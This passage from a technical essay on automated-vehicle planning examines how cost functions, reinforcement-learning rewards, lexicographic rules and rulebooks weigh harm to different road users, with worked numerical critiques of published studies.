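The formulas bear out the point about conflict. Take two people with risks a and b, where a is the larger, and give average risk and equality the same weight, as Geisslinger and colleagues did in their tests. Then

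$$J_B+J_E=\frac{a+b}{2}+(a-b)=1.5a-0.5b$$

The minus sign means the cost falls when the safer person's risk rises. In the levelling-down example from the previous section, these two terms add up to 0.07 for the path with risks of 0.05 and 0.01, and to 0.05 for the path where both risks are 0.05. Unless another term outweighs the difference, the planner picks the path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. The same happens with any number of road users, because raising the lowest risk reduces J_E by twice as much as it increases J_B. Designers can prevent this by giving equality at most half the weight of average risk.

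The worst-case term can also make the planner choose a path with a higher average risk. Suppose one path carries a 50 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.3 to one of two people, and another carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6. If γ is 1 and the first three terms have equal weights, the first path has a cost of about 0.53 and the second about 0.60, so the planner chooses the first, even though a collision is 500 times as likely. If γ is 10, the costs are about 0.23 and 0.007, and it chooses the second. The choice therefore depends on the exponent γ, for which the theory gives no value.

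The responsibility term, J_R, also has a scaling problem. Geisslinger and colleagues give it the same weight as average risk, J_B, so that raising a responsible person's risk never lowers the total cost unless it brings some other benefit. But J_B is divided by the number of road users and J_R, as printed, is not. In a scene with ten road users, raising the risk to a pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.2 by 0.01 adds 0.001 through J_B and subtracts 0.002 through J_R, so the total cost falls when the pedestrian is put in more danger. Dividing J_R by ten as well prevents this.

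All three problems can be fixed, and none is a reason to avoid estimating harm to everyone. They do suggest that adding plausible principles together can still produce an implausible result, and that designers should test a cost function on small cases like these before using it in traffic.

### 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing planners. Some scenes come from recordings of real traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

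Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ego vehicle's risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users, were significantly lower under the ethical one. Both planners reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard planner, which is a weak baseline because it isn't designed to reduce risk.

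Geisslinger and colleagues also added up the harm in the collisions that happened in the simulation. The totals broadly agreed with the predicted risks, but for vulnerable road users the ethical planner's calculated harm was similar to the selfish planner's, so its advantage was no longer clear. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are reasonable, but the collision results are closer to what we care about than the predicted risks are, and they support the ethical planner less strongly.

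The levelling-down problem also makes the results harder to interpret. With the weights used in the test, the planner can lower its cost by raising the ego vehicle's risk even when this protects nobody. A higher risk to the ego vehicle therefore does not by itself show that the planner raised it to protect someone else.

### Risk as other road users see it

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and three co-authors object that Geisslinger and colleagues calculate risk only from the ego vehicle's point of view. They say this ignores that one road user may be hurt worse than the other in the same collision, and that one may know less about what the other will do. The objection about injury seems mistaken, because Geisslinger and colleagues calculate harm separately for each party, but the objection about knowledge is fair. When an automated car overtakes from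 another driver's blind spot, its software may calculate with high confidence that the gap is safe while the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

Their planner therefore estimates two risks for every other road user o at each future moment t. One is the risk of a collision as the ego vehicle sees it, and the other is the risk as o would see it, given how uncertain o is about the ego vehicle's plans. For N other road users, the costs are

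$$J_{\text{ego}}=\frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o}d_t\,R_{\text{ego}}(o,t),\qquad J_{\text{others}}=\frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o}d_t\,R_{o}(t)$$

where w sets the weight of risk against following the route, and d_t sets how much each moment counts. An egoistic planner minimises the first cost, an altruistic one the second, and a collective one the average of the two.

The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios. Of these, 547 were variations on one handmade T-junction, 71 were handmade merges and 65 came from recordings of a US highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the ego vehicle's risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the score of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the ego vehicle at much greater risk and did not consistently help others more than the collective planner did.

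In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited. In a merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do. Otherwise, it slowed down to take a larger gap behind them.

On average, the cars drove almost alike. In each group of scenarios, the collective car's average distance to the nearest road user was within 21 centimetres of the egoistic car's, and the average distance travelled differed by less than 2 per cent. A few important near misses may barely change these averages. Still, a 20 per cent fall in the risk score doesn't mean that 20 per cent fewer people would be hurt, because the score is based on kinetic energy, like the January 2026 method discussed earlier, rather than on injuries.

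The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, to low, moderate or high, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. They gave everyone in a scene the same level, so the test never included the case that motivates the idea, in which one driver has seen the car and another hasn't.

It is also unclear whether an estimate of harm should include another person's uncertainty. A cyclist who hasn't noticed a car is in more danger only if they act differently as a result, for example by swerving into its path. That is a good reason to drive predictably, but a planner could account for the danger by predicting the swerve. The simulation couldn't show this effect because the other road users didn't react to the car.

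### A barrier or pedestrians

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a planner for dilemmas only. A car that can't stop in time must hit a rigid barrier or steer into a group of pedestrians. For the pedestrians, the planner uses the impact speed. For the occupants, it uses how far the front of the car crumples, which it calculates by treating the car as a mass m on a spring of stiffness k:

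$$\text{crumpling}=v\sqrt{m/k}$$

Pickering and Burnham took the stiffness from a detailed computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. They then put both measures on a common five-level scale. The weights rise steeply so that the planner avoids the worst collisions. The weight for level n is (n!)², where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Level | Weight per person | Pedestrian hit at | Car crumples by |
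|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 km/h | 0.27 m |
| 2 | 4 | 40 km/h | 0.42 m |
| 3 | 36 | 56 km/h | 0.58 m |
| 4 | 576 | 72 km/h | 0.73 m |
| 5 | 14,400 | 89 km/h | 0.89 m |

In the main example, a car with two occupants brakes from 72 to 62 km/h before the impact. The cost function gives 476 for hitting two pedestrians and 390 for hitting the barrier, so the car hits the barrier.

That result depends on an arithmetical slip. The car crumples by 0.687 metres, about 71 per cent of the way from level 3 to level 4. By Pickering and Burnham's own formula, each occupant's cost is therefore

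$$0.295\times 36+0.705\times 576\approx 417$$

The cost function gives a total of 834 for the two occupants. The published figure of 390 comes from swapping the two shares. With the correct total, the car steers into the two pedestrians, and it would also steer into three, for whom the total is 715.

The injury curves discussed earlier suggest that hitting the three pedestrians would be a terrible choice. At 60 km/h, each has about a 75 per cent chance of a serious or worse injury, which means more than two such injuries on average. Belted front-seat occupants in the German data reached a 10 per cent risk only at 70 km/h, or 0.2 expected injuries for two people. Even if a 2010 Yaris protects its occupants much less well than the cars in that sample, hitting the barrier is clearly better. The planner gets this wrong because the same number on its scale stands for different injuries, which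 makes the shared scale of little use. It treats a pedestrian hit at 56 km/h as no worse off than a car occupant protected by a crumple zone.

### Learning to stay under a limit

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward covers speed, progress, smooth driving and arrival. Harm is a separate cost, built from Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula and their principles of average risk, equality and worst case. The software must maximise its reward while keeping the expected cost over time below a limit.

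High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the software revisits them more often during training. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 scenarios from recordings of US city traffic and tested it on 75 others. The table shows average risk scores. A "selfish" cost counts only the ego vehicle's risk. In the rows marked "penalty", the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward instead of limiting it.

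| Version | Risk to ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, penalty | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Ethical, penalty | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Selfish, limit of 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical, limit of 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish, limit of 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, limit of 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the reduction in other road users' risk came from having any risk limit. Even the selfish version with a limit of 0.6 cut their risk by three quarters, since avoiding a collision protects both parties. Counting everyone's risk cut it by a further 28 per cent, though the scores varied so much between scenarios that 75 are too few to establish the size of the difference. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also makes the ego vehicle safer. This held at the stricter limit, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish version had the lower ego risk.

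In one scenario, the version without a risk cost squeezed past a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic, while the ethical version stayed behind. This is encouraging, but the risk formula is poorly suited to such cases because it sets the collision probability to zero unless the most likely positions of the car and the other road user overlap. Passing a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare therefore counts as having no risk, although a small wobble would cause a collision. Li and Okhrin also used the pedestrians' and cyclists' real future paths, with some random error added, instead of predictions. A car on the road can't know those paths.

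### How many crashes for how much progress

A reward function that rewards arriving and penalizes crashing implies an exchange rate between the two. In 2021, Knox and colleagues audited published reward functions for automated driving by calculating, for each one, the crash risk at which driving is worth the same as not driving at all.

Li and Okhrin's reward function shows how this works. The software gets 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. Standing still earns nothing for speed or progress. If p is the probability that a drive ends by hitting a pedestrian, and the car otherwise arrives, the two options are equally good when

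$$25(1-p)-15p=0,\qquad p=\frac{25}{40}=62.5\%$$

On these points alone, driving scores better than standing still as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 62.5 per cent. For hitting another vehicle, the threshold is 71 per cent. If a scenario covered 200 metres, the pedestrian threshold would equal one pedestrian hit every 320 metres. American police record about one crash of any kind every half a million miles. Rewards for speed and progress would raise the thresholds, and the penalty for jerky driving would lower them.

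The software doesn't necessarily hit pedestrians that often, because it can usually score higher by slowing down and arriving safely. The exchange rate matters only when safety and progress conflict, but that is when we most want it to be right. To make standing still score better than taking a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian, the designers would have to raise the penalty from 15 points to about 25 million.

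A penalty of that size would swamp every other reward, which is a good argument for limiting risk separately. A limit implies an exchange rate too, though it is harder to see. During training, the algorithm adjusts a multiplier λ and maximises

$$\text{reward}-\lambda\,(\text{risk cost}-\text{limit})$$

λ is the amount of reward that the software will give up to reduce the risk cost by one unit. In a cost function with fixed prices, the designer chooses that figure. Here the designer chooses the limit, and training produces the price. An auditor should therefore ask for the final value of λ as well as the limit.

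### Learning the weights from people

Designers could also try to learn the weights from people's judgments. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Ethical Decision Head* for emergencies in which braking isn't enough and the car must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Their software has no injury model and only counts the pedestrians the car would hit. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of people in each direction, rather than a drive in a simulator.

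Two college-age volunteers with no training in ethics compared pairs of responses and said which was more appropriate. A reward model then learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that someone prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 1 means 73 per cent. The learned scores made up 70 per cent of the reward, and basic safety rules made up the other 30 per cent.

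Mbrice and colleagues trained the software on 160 of their 200 scenarios and tested it on the other 40. With feedback from volunteers, it chose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. Without that feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the volunteers rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the software accurately learned this preference.

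A simpler explanation, that the reward model was fitted to too few judgments, seems at least as likely. The software trained on human feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why it avoided one side of the road. The researchers report that the reward model overfitted and warn that the results reflect only two people. The study is therefore weak evidence about human values, though it shows how a learned reward can lead to behaviour that nobody would have specified.

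### Grading a planner with its own harm model

The three driving planners that performed well were evaluated on scores closely related to the ones they minimise, so their lower scores show that the optimisation works but can't show that the harm model is right.

For example, in the earlier scene with the pedestrian and the oncoming car, braking would cause an expected 0.040 serious injuries and steering 0.016. Suppose the harm model puts the pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 3 per cent instead of the true 10. The planner then calculates 0.012 for braking, so it brakes. The expected harm is a quarter lower than for steering according to the model, but is actually 2.5 times as high.

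Such simulations are still useful for comparing designs. If two planners use the same harm model and differ only in whose harm they count, their scores show how that difference shifts risk between people, provided the model's errors don't favour one group. The simulations also show whether a planner that counts everyone's harm can drive at all, since a very cautious one might never set off.

A more informative test would grade the planner with a different injury curve from the one it plans with, fitted to different crashes. The simulated drivers and pedestrians would react to the car. The test would also report who was hit and at what speed, so that other researchers could apply their own curves. Geisslinger and colleagues' tally of simulated collisions is a step in this direction, although it uses their own harm formula.

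Public documents reveal little about how vehicles already on the road estimate harm. The low damage score in Waymo's 2024 recall report shows that at least one deployed system has rated objects by the damage that hitting them would do. Google's lane-change patent describes a calculation of expected harm, but that doesn't prove that any car uses the method. Neither document states whether the planner adds up expected injuries to everyone on the road, or how it weighs delay against preventing an injury.

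## Rules and priorities that a sum of costs handles badly

A planner that minimises a cost gives each path a single number and ranks the paths by it. Many people want a car to follow a different kind of priority, such as putting life before property whatever the amounts, or never steering into a bystander. Whether a cost can express such priorities is partly a mathematical question.

### What a single number can rank

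In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a cost function can represent any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of outcomes that vary along numerical scales, such as dollars or probabilities. Complete means that of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuous means that if A is better than B, a small enough change to either leaves A better. The theorem guarantees only that some cost function exists. A cost function that adds up probabilities times prices, as the harm formula does, needs stronger assumptions.

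Strict priority of life over property breaks continuity. Under this rule, the planner takes the path with the lower risk of death and considers property damage only if the risks are equal. Engineers call this order lexicographic because a dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose paths A and B both carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, but A causes $50,000 of damage and B only $100. The planner chooses B, but if B's risk rises by any amount, even one in a trillion, it chooses A instead.

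Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, cite Debreu for the result that no cost function of any form can represent such an order. Suppose a function J did represent it. For each risk r, the path with $1 of damage would have a higher J than the path with none, leaving a gap between the two values. Every path with a higher risk would have a J above that gap, so the gaps for different risks would never overlap. Each gap would contain a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so there would be at least as many fractions as values of r. But we can number the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Cantor proved that we can't do this with all the values on a continuous scale, so J can't exist.

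A planner that minimizes a weighted sum of costs will accept some added risk of death to avoid enough damage, however high the finite price assigned to a death. At $1 trillion per death, for example, it will still accept an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death to avoid more than $1,000 of damage.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, criticise strict priority for being too sensitive to negligible differences, which may be a point in favour of the cost function. If one path violates the top rule by 3.005 and the next rule by 100, and another violates them by 3.006 and 2, strict priority picks the first path. No car can measure its surroundings well enough for the 0.001 difference to mean anything.

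### Imitating strict priority with large weights

If each rule has only finitely many levels of violation, a large enough weight reproduces strict priority exactly. Halder and colleagues use this to plan a path around a broken-down vehicle. Their example has two levels for collision (0 or 1), seven for lack of progress (0 to 6) and four for leaving the lane (0 to 3). They pack the levels into the binary digits of one number, which for this example comes to

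$$J=32\,(\text{collision})+4\,(\text{lack of progress})+(\text{leaving the lane})$$

The two less important rules total at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane has a cost of 5, staying behind it 20, and hitting it 48.

The planner loses detail this way. With a single level for collision, it treats a bump at walking pace the same as a fatal crash. Designers can add levels, but two almost identical paths on either side of a boundary will still count as a full level apart. Two paths within one level count as equal, so the planner chooses between them using a less important rule and may pick the one that is worse on the more important rule.

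Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude greater than others, the optimisation can become poorly conditioned, which leads to rapidly changing inputs or extreme actions. Suppose a solver minimises 1,000,000x² + y² by moving downhill in steps. Its steps must be tiny, or it will overshoot in the steep x direction and swing from side to side. With steps that small, it needs about 700,000 of them to halve y. If x is how far the car intrudes into a pedestrian's space and y is how roughly it steers, the solver will probably run out of time before it has smoothed the steering. Gerdes and Thornton compare the difficulty to Pascal's wager, in which the penalty for wrongly rejecting God is so great that it outweighs every other consideration.

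Penlington and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with moderate weights and moving them further apart as the solver runs. In a test problem with two rules, the solver reached the best solution from every starting point when the weights separated slowest, but from only 2.5 per cent of starting points when they separated fastest.

The shape of the penalty matters as well. Suppose the car would ideally drive 1 metre over a lane line to pass an obstacle, and driving z metres over the line has a comfort cost of (z − 1)². If the designers add a penalty of wz for crossing, any w of 2 or more keeps the car exactly on its own side. If they use wz² instead, the best position is

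$$z=\frac{1}{1+w}$$

which is 1 centimetre over the line when w is 99 and never quite reaches zero. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove a general version of this for several ranked rules. With linear penalties, they can calculate which weights reproduce the strict order in a given situation, but with squared ones no finite weight does so when a rule conflicts with the car's other goals.

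Hajieghrary and colleagues, who work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, also tested the common practice of weighting safety, law and comfort in the ratio 100:10:1. In nine of eleven types of driving scene, the weights they calculated were nearly equal. Where the scenes required a minimum comfort weight, it was about 89, compared with 10 in the common setting. No single set of weights worked throughout a drive, and a typical set had stopped working by the next moment they sampled. The results come only from simulation, but they suggest that designers who use widely spaced weights to enforce priorities should check whether the weights do so.

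A weight can give the same choice of path as strict priority for one set of options without ranking all possible paths in the same order, so none of this contradicts Debreu.

### A car that never sets off

Any driving carries some risk, so a planner that gave people's safety strict priority over mobility would never move the car. It would stay parked however urgently the passengers needed to travel, even in a medical emergency.

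Absolute moral prohibitions raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that even if it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, we still need a way to judge an act with a tiny risk of killing one. An obvious answer is to set a threshold, such as Geisslinger and colleagues' maximum acceptable risk, below which the prohibition doesn't apply.

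In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) describe a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we don't know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Someone who holds that we may never kill the innocent has to set a threshold for how sure of the skier's guilt we must be before shooting. Smith and Jackson object that two acts can each meet the threshold when the pair taken together does not.

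This can easily happen on the road. Suppose the threshold is a 0.001 chance of seriously injuring someone, and the car comes up behind two cyclists riding some distance apart. Passing each one carries a risk of 0.0009. Each pass is allowed on its own, but the chance of injuring at least one cyclist is about 0.0018, so passing both is forbidden. A planner that plans five seconds ahead may evaluate the passes separately and make both, while one that plans ten seconds ahead may rule out passing both, although the danger to the cyclists is the same.

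Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that such prohibitions protect individual people, so there is no reason to combine the risks to different people. Each cyclist has a claim not to face a risk above 0.001, and the car respects both claims. This seems a good answer for two cyclists, but the car may pass the same cyclist again after every red light, and those risks do add up. As noted earlier, a limit on the risk to each person also does not limit the total harm, so designers would still need something like a sum of expected harm to do that.

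Thresholds also make the planner's treatment of risk change abruptly. At a risk of 0.00099, the planner may weigh the danger against a few seconds' delay, but at 0.00101 no delay is long enough to justify the risk. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *In Dubious Battle*, rejects thresholds for decisions about killing under uncertainty and fits those decisions into a broader decision theory. In a planner, that could mean giving a violated duty a high but finite cost and multiplying it by the probability of the violation.

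Ordinary moral judgment may be closer to threshold deontology, the view that people have rights we may override only when enough is at stake, than to an absolute ban. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) went beyond the standard choice between one life and five and found that people's judgments are sensitive to both the ratio of lives and the probabilities.

### Steering into someone who was safe

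Many people think it is worse to steer into an uninvolved person than to fail to stop in time for someone already in the car's path, even if the injuries are the same. In the earlier scene with the pedestrian and the oncoming car, braking in the lane had an expected harm of 0.040 serious injuries and steering had 0.016. Steering therefore scores better under the formula, but half of its expected harm falls on an oncoming driver who would have been safe if the ego vehicle had stayed in its lane.

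Philosophers usually discuss this as the difference between doing harm and allowing it. That distinction doesn't fit a car very well, because a car that brakes and still hits a pedestrian does the harm itself. The two paths differ in that one continues an existing danger while the other creates a danger for somebody new.

A designer could put that difference into the cost by naming a default path u₀, such as braking as hard as possible in the lane, and adding a surcharge for making outsiders worse off than they would be on the default path:

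$$J(u)=\sum_i R_i(u)+k\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{outsiders}}\max\bigl(0,\;R_i(u)-R_i(u_0)\bigr)$$

R_i is the risk to person i, the outsiders are everyone not in the ego vehicle, and k is the size of the surcharge. Steering now has a cost of 0.016 + 0.008k, and braking still has a cost of 0.040. The car brakes if k is above 3, which means a new danger to a bystander counts more than four times as heavily as an existing one.

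There is a case for some surcharge. People on the pavement or in the opposite lane rely on cars to stay where they belong, and cars that left their lane whenever doing so lowered the sum would make everyone's surroundings less predictable. Risk estimates are also less certain for a swerve, because they depend on how a surprised driver will react. Both reasons concern consequences, so a defender of the plain sum can say that a good enough estimate of harm would already include them. People who think causing harm is wrong in itself would want the surcharge even with such an estimate.

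The default action is hard to define. "Brake in the lane" works on a straight road, but the right default is less clear if the car is already halfway through a lane change. The designers have to define the default for every situation, and two reasonable definitions can lead to opposite choices.

### Writing duties into the outcomes

The surcharge is an example of what philosophers call consequentialising, which means taking a duty that seems to concern more than results and including it in the description of the outcome. The outcome "a driver is injured" becomes "a driver is injured because this car steered into them", which ranks lower.

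Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that not every moral theory can be treated this way. If they all could, consequentialism wouldn't rule out any of them. He breaks consequentialism into three conditions and describes moral theories that violate each.

Agent neutrality requires everyone to rank outcomes the same way. Suppose car A could steer into one bystander to stop cars B and C from each steering into a bystander. If steering into a bystander is equally bad whichever car does it, one such act is better than two, and A should steer. A duty that forbids A to do this needs a ranking in which A's own act is worse than the other two together. B would need a different ranking, in which B's own act is the worst.

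The condition that there are no moral dilemmas requires at least one permissible option in every situation. A cost function always meets this condition, because some path on the planner's list has the lowest cost. It therefore can't represent a theory on which the car does wrong whether it hits the pedestrian or the driver. This doesn't affect the steering, because the car has to take one of the paths anyway. But it may matter after a crash, when a victim asks whether the carmaker owes them an apology as well as compensation, because knowing that the car took the lowest-cost path doesn't settle that question.

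Brown calls the remaining condition dominance. Since the three conditions together make up consequentialism, dominance has to rule out any non-consequentialist verdicts that the other two allow. These include circular verdicts that no set of costs can reproduce, such as path A being better than B, B better than C and C better than A.

*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes the limit on agent neutrality. It argues that everyone can share one ranking of outcomes if those outcomes are assessed from a first-person point of view, as in "I steer into a bystander". Fleet software already works much like this, because every car runs the same cost function but "ego vehicle" refers to a different car in each. So designers can include a duty not to steer into bystanders in a single formula, whether or not that formula counts as agent-neutral.

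The more serious problem is the lack of evidence for k. Wage studies help to price an injury, and crash records help to predict one, but neither helps to set k. Its value would have to come from a moral judgment, and a regulator reading the cost function would need to know that the other numbers have a different source.

### Constraints and three simple rules

Gerdes and Thornton prefer to write the most important duties as constraints. They argue that it makes little sense to set the cost of hitting a pedestrian at a thousand or a million times the cost of a sharp turn of the wheel, because the car should avoid the collision however sharply it has to turn.

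Sometimes no path meets every constraint, and more constraints make this more likely. The planner still has to do something, so engineers soften the constraints with slack variables. If g(u) measures how far path u intrudes into a pedestrian's space, the hard constraint is g(u) ≤ 0. The soft version is

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u)+w\,s\qquad\text{with}\quad g(u)\le s,\quad s\ge 0$$

The slack s, penalized by a large weight w, is the amount of intrusion the planner allows. If a clear path exists, the penalty should keep s at zero. If not, the planner keeps the intrusion small, and the different weights on the constraints determine which one it violates. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that this brings back consequentialist weighing in a dilemma.

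They propose three rules for automated vehicles, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would conflict with rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would conflict with rule 1 or 2.

The planner needs only the class of each object. It doesn't have to estimate injuries, masses or ages, and it can't single out a rider for wearing a helmet.

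Suppose a car on a rural road can either brake in its lane and hit a pedestrian at 10 km/h, or swerve and hit an oncoming car head-on at a closing speed of 112 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's curve gives the pedestrian about a 3 per cent chance of a serious or worse injury. Lübbe and colleagues' curve gives each driver a 10 per cent chance in the head-on crash, so the expected number of such injuries is 0.20 for the two drivers, compared with about 0.03 for the pedestrian. The rules would make the car swerve, even though the expected harm is more than six times as high.

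Rules 2 and 3 can go wrong in a similar way. If the ego vehicle must hit either an empty parked car or a concrete pillar at 70 km/h, the rules require it to hit the pillar, which spares the parked car but protects no one. Hitting a parked car of equal mass changes the ego vehicle's velocity by about 35 km/h, while hitting the pillar changes it by 70 km/h. On the invented injury curve from earlier, this raises the passenger's risk of serious injury from about 1.3 to 31 per cent.

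Gerdes and Thornton write that since unavoidable collisions should be very rare, "society might accept suboptimal outcomes in return for the clarity" of cars that visibly respect human life. This trade is reasonable if the rules and the harm estimates seldom conflict, and clarity does help pedestrians decide whether to trust a car. But in the rural example, the harm falls on the oncoming driver, who did nothing to cause the emergency. The example is also hard to reconcile with Gerdes and Thornton's own view that the car is responsible for not initiating a collision, because their ranking makes it initiate one.

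Classification errors affect the rules more abruptly than they affect a cost function. Suppose a roll of carpet has fallen onto the road, and the software's confidence that it is a person varies between 48 and 52 per cent. If the planner acts on the most likely label, the object moves between rule 3 and rule 1, and each change reverses the planner's choice between hitting the object and hitting a car in the next lane. A cost function would instead use the expected harm of hitting the object, which changes by only about 8 per cent and would rarely alter the choice.

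Even when a road user is labelled correctly, it may be unclear which rule applies. A motorcycle is a vehicle, so rule 2 ranks hitting a motorcyclist the same as hitting a truck. But motorcyclists reach a 10 per cent risk of serious injury at nearly the same speed as cyclists, whom rule 1 protects.

### Traffic laws as costs

Gerdes and Thornton considered adding a fourth rule that the car must obey traffic laws unless doing so conflicts with the other three. They decided that costs suit these laws better, because human drivers treat the laws as guidelines. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, and they would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles per hour over the limit.

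In their simulations, a car on a two-lane road meets an obstacle in its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, creating a bigger obstacle for everyone behind it. If the boundaries are soft constraints, the car passes on the left where passing is allowed and the oncoming lane is clear, or uses the shoulder if the oncoming lane is too dangerous.

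In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested such choices with a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. She also developed a speed controller for pedestrian crossings, using a method called value sensitive design to turn human values into engineering specifications. The controller estimates how likely the pedestrian is to cross and chooses how to accelerate or brake based on that estimate. So even a planner built around rules needs probabilities when it approaches a crossing.

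### Solving for one priority at a time

A planner can follow rules in strict order of priority without using weights. It first finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule. Then it holds that violation fixed and minimises the violation of the second rule, and so on down the list. Wang, Khajepour and colleagues built such a decision-making system in 2020, combining lexicographic optimisation with model predictive control, the standard method of planning a few seconds ahead and constantly replanning. The drawback is speed, because the planner has to solve a separate problem for each level of priority every time it replans, which may be 10 to 100 times a second.

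*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, a more flexible system that the team used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates it. For instance, a speed-limit rule can measure how long the car spends over the limit. No path counts as infeasible, so the planner can always look for the least bad one.

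*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule may have priority over another, two may rank equally, or they may be incomparable. A rulebook can therefore leave two paths unranked. No cost function can do this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A regulator could set only the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to carmakers. The car still has to choose a path, so developers add priorities until the order is complete.

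Censi and colleagues tested how a car's choice changes when causing a collision counts as worse than suffering one. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With its braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

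The second rulebook protects the bystander without a surcharge k, but the strict order of those two rules treats the slightest collision for which the car is at fault as worse than the most severe one that somebody else caused. A carmaker might like that order because of liability, even where it leads to worse injuries. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative hierarchy and say that rules on safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers. Their production rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

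Solving the rules in order can also leave the planner stuck with a worse plan, because each rule is settled before the next is considered. Penlington and colleagues compared this rule-by-rule method with their own in simulations based on Waymo's recorded traffic. The five rules, in order, covered collisions, the correct side of the road, the speed limit, arrival time and lane-keeping. The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In 15 versions of a scene where a vehicle cuts in and joins a traffic jam, the rule-by-rule method always stayed behind the jam. Penlington and colleagues' method moved to the free lane in 14 of them and did better by the strict ranking in 13.

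Over those 15 versions, however, their method's average violation of the collision rule, which includes keeping enough clearance, was higher, at 0.0038 compared with 0.00006 for the method that waited. Someone who applied strict priority to the averages would choose to wait, even though changing lanes did better in most of the individual runs. A fleet operator also needs to decide how to combine results across many drives, which a strict order over rules doesn't settle.

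### Is a ranking of classes a harm model?

The three rules are close to a very simple estimate of harm. The harm formula gives nearly the same choices if we assign the same enormous cost to every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, a much smaller cost to every collision with a vehicle, and a still smaller cost to every other collision, and then round each collision probability to 0 or 1.

Ranking pedestrians above vehicles is often right as an estimate of harm. The table compares hitting a pedestrian with hitting an oncoming car of equal mass, with one person in each car. It uses Monfort and Mueller's curve for the pedestrian and, for the drivers, the invented curve, which reaches a 10 per cent risk at the same closing speed as Lübbe and colleagues' curve.

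| Speed at which the car would hit the pedestrian | Hitting the oncoming car does more harm above a closing speed of |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 91 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 123 km/h |

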